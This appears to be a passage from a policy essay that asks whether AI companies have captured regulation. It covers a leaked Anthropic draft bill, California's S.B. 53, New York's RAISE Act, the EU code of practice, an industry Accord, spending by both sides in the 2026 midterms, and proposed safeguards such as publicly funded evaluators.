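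A revenue threshold also doesn't help when only some kinds of company can follow a rule. Meta and Mistral release models that anyone can download and modify. They could pay for an audit, but they cannot monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor and shut down models they run themselves, so a law that required such controls for every frontier model would favor them.

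### One bill, both accusations

In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded company, was on the defensive.

Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and he warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The European Union uses the same threshold, while California's is ten times higher. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies every year unless the law also has a revenue threshold or lets someone change the computing one.

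Safety advocates criticized the same bill as too weak. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that it would override state laws without replacing them with a strong national standard. The government would have to ask a court to block a dangerous model, but he thinks it should be able to block the model first and argue afterward. Its only source of information from inside a company would probably be an evaluator the company chose. The bill also kept California's threshold for a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face hack fell far short of that threshold.

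Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the draft would let a court halt a model used only inside a company, require reports when a model broke out of containment, and leave state common-law liability unchanged. Anthropic also wanted to rewrite the section on state laws to clarify their role. He defended the catastrophe threshold by saying it came straight from California law. Industry had helped narrow that law, which Anthropic was now citing as the accepted standard for the whole country.

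Sacks and Mowshowitz could both be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still demand too little of each. Such a law might burden startups with paperwork while barely restraining the leading companies. Congress has not adopted the draft, so for now it is evidence of what Anthropic would accept but not evidence of regulatory capture.

### Did industry weaken the rules?

The more plausible accusation against the laws and agreements already in place is that industry made them too weak. S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU code of practice and the Accord each need to be judged separately, and some provisions in each fare worse than others.

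S.B. 53 meets both conditions in part. Legislative staff named opposition as the reason for the September 2025 changes, which is direct evidence of influence. By the state's own standards, the public lost something, because the changes removed the outside checks that Newsom's experts had recommended and helped create the reporting gap that Senator Wiener later called a mistake.

The best defense of giving up audits is that Newsom might have vetoed a stronger bill, leaving no law at all. That is a good excuse for the legislators but a weaker one for the trade groups, since the industry's opposition was one reason to expect a veto. Still, the law as a whole is not captured. It created new duties and penalties that benefit the public, and some trade groups asked Newsom to veto even the weakened version. California has also started to build an auditing system, so the loss of audits may not be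 permanent.

The evidence of capture is weaker for the RAISE Act. New York dropped the bill's release ban and audits after trade groups lobbied against it, but the example of S.B. 53 and pressure from the federal government could also explain the changes. If there was capture, some of it may have come from California, where trade groups had already weakened the text. They benefited again when New York copied it.

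In the EU, companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else, so their influence is easy to show, but the outcome is mostly not what they wanted. The final code requires independent evaluation before release, which industry groups had called burdensome, and it goes beyond the companies' own frameworks in other ways.

The treatment of discrimination comes closest to capture. The third draft made addressing discrimination optional, as Google and Microsoft had asked, but the chairs gave a legal reason, so lobbying may not have caused the change. The chairs also wanted the code to resemble the companies' own frameworks, most of which ignored human rights. Experts described this kind of agenda-setting to Wei and colleagues, and it would have influenced the code even if nobody had written to the chairs. The final text restored part of what the draft had removed, so the adopted code is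 not captured, though it came close on this point.

Company influence is clearest in the Accord. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it, and the signatories write the standards and choose their auditors. The Accord on its own does the public no obvious harm, because the signatories are under no less control than before they signed. It would become capture if it took the place of a law, for instance if Congress overrode the states and left the Accord as the main check on the companies. Trump's remark that AI companies should police themselves is a sign that this could happen.

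One signatory has since asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and some control over the pace of development. If the other signatories cite the Accord to oppose such a law, the case for calling the result regulatory capture will be much stronger.

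### Money from both camps

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels that year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission were with industry.

In the 2026 midterm elections, AI money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future wants light national regulation, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relies partly on the groups' own accounts.

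| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Amodei, Anthropic and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

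Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which inflates its success rate. Its clearest victory was the defeat of Bores, whose side spent almost twice as much. It also spent more than $4 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of S.B. 53, to Congress.

The table leaves out much of the industry's political money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Part of the Brockmans' money went through Leading the Future, so adding the figures together could count some money twice.

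As voters turned against AI, some donors pulled back. Meta reportedly took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future's network, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis of federal records cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

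This money can't explain most of the laws already passed, because it came too late. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, weeks before legislators narrowed S.B. 53 and four months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The threat of its spending could have made politicians more cautious, but nobody has shown that it did. The money may affect the federal law that Congress writes next. Stigler's followers should look at Public First as closely as safety advocates look at Leading the Future, because an AI company funds Public First and the group supports rules that the company would have to follow.

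Companies also don't always get the policies they pay for. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda were calling his improvised crackdown on AI models worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build their own expertise, publish more about lobbying, give civil society better access, and find independent funding for the people who study and check AI. They call these suggestions preliminary. The evidence for each is uneven and comes largely from elsewhere.

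The best evidence on in-house expertise comes from other industries. Food inspectors who took their own samples spotted failures that company paperwork could have hidden, while the aviation regulator relied on Boeing and missed a failure. Expertise did not help much without the power to take measurements. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details because they have the numbers, and compared arguing with them to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

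Expert staff can also make legislators more cautious about regulating. The same staffer said that offices with more technical knowledge are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be an improvement, but it is worrying if companies pay for the experts, as some have done in Congress.

Published records of company input help people detect capture, but there is much less evidence that they prevent it. Anyone can see why S.B. 53 lost its audits, since a committee published its reason, but nobody outside the Chinese government can trace the 2023 changes in the same way. Most of the experts interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb the industry, though one thought that forcing officials to disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help slightly.

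The standard record also misses the most important information. Nine interviews pointed to companies withholding facts, and only one to companies flooding officials with too many. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups in federal consultations. A log of what companies submitted will not show what they withheld, so officials would also need to record the questions that companies declined to answer. Legislatures could go further and list, next to each late amendment, the organizations that requested it.

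No study has compared similar rules drafted with and without equal access for companies and civil society, so the evidence on whether equal access matters is only suggestive. Civil society groups had less access than companies to the drafters of the EU code, but they still regained part of what they had lost on discrimination, probably because they could read the published draft and protest.

A policy executive at a think tank in the EU told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may come before a draft exists, because it determines what the draft will look like. If this is right, a government that consults only once it has a draft is consulting too late. But giving more groups earlier access takes time, and Wei and colleagues warn that it could slow policy down while the technology moves quickly.

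**Independent funding** is the only one of these safeguards with experimental evidence. In the Gujarat experiment, payment from a central fund was one of several changes that made pollution auditors more honest. A company that pays its own evaluator gives it an incentive to be less honest. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

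Evaluators funded by donations avoid that problem but can still have indirect ties to AI companies. METR, the evaluator Amodei named in his essay, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties don't show that METR has ever softened a finding, and METR helped investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. But the connection gives people who dislike a finding an easy reason to dismiss it.

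A government could instead charge large developers a fee and pay evaluators from a public fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Officials would then choose who gets paid, rather than the company or a donor, but officials have biases too. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic.
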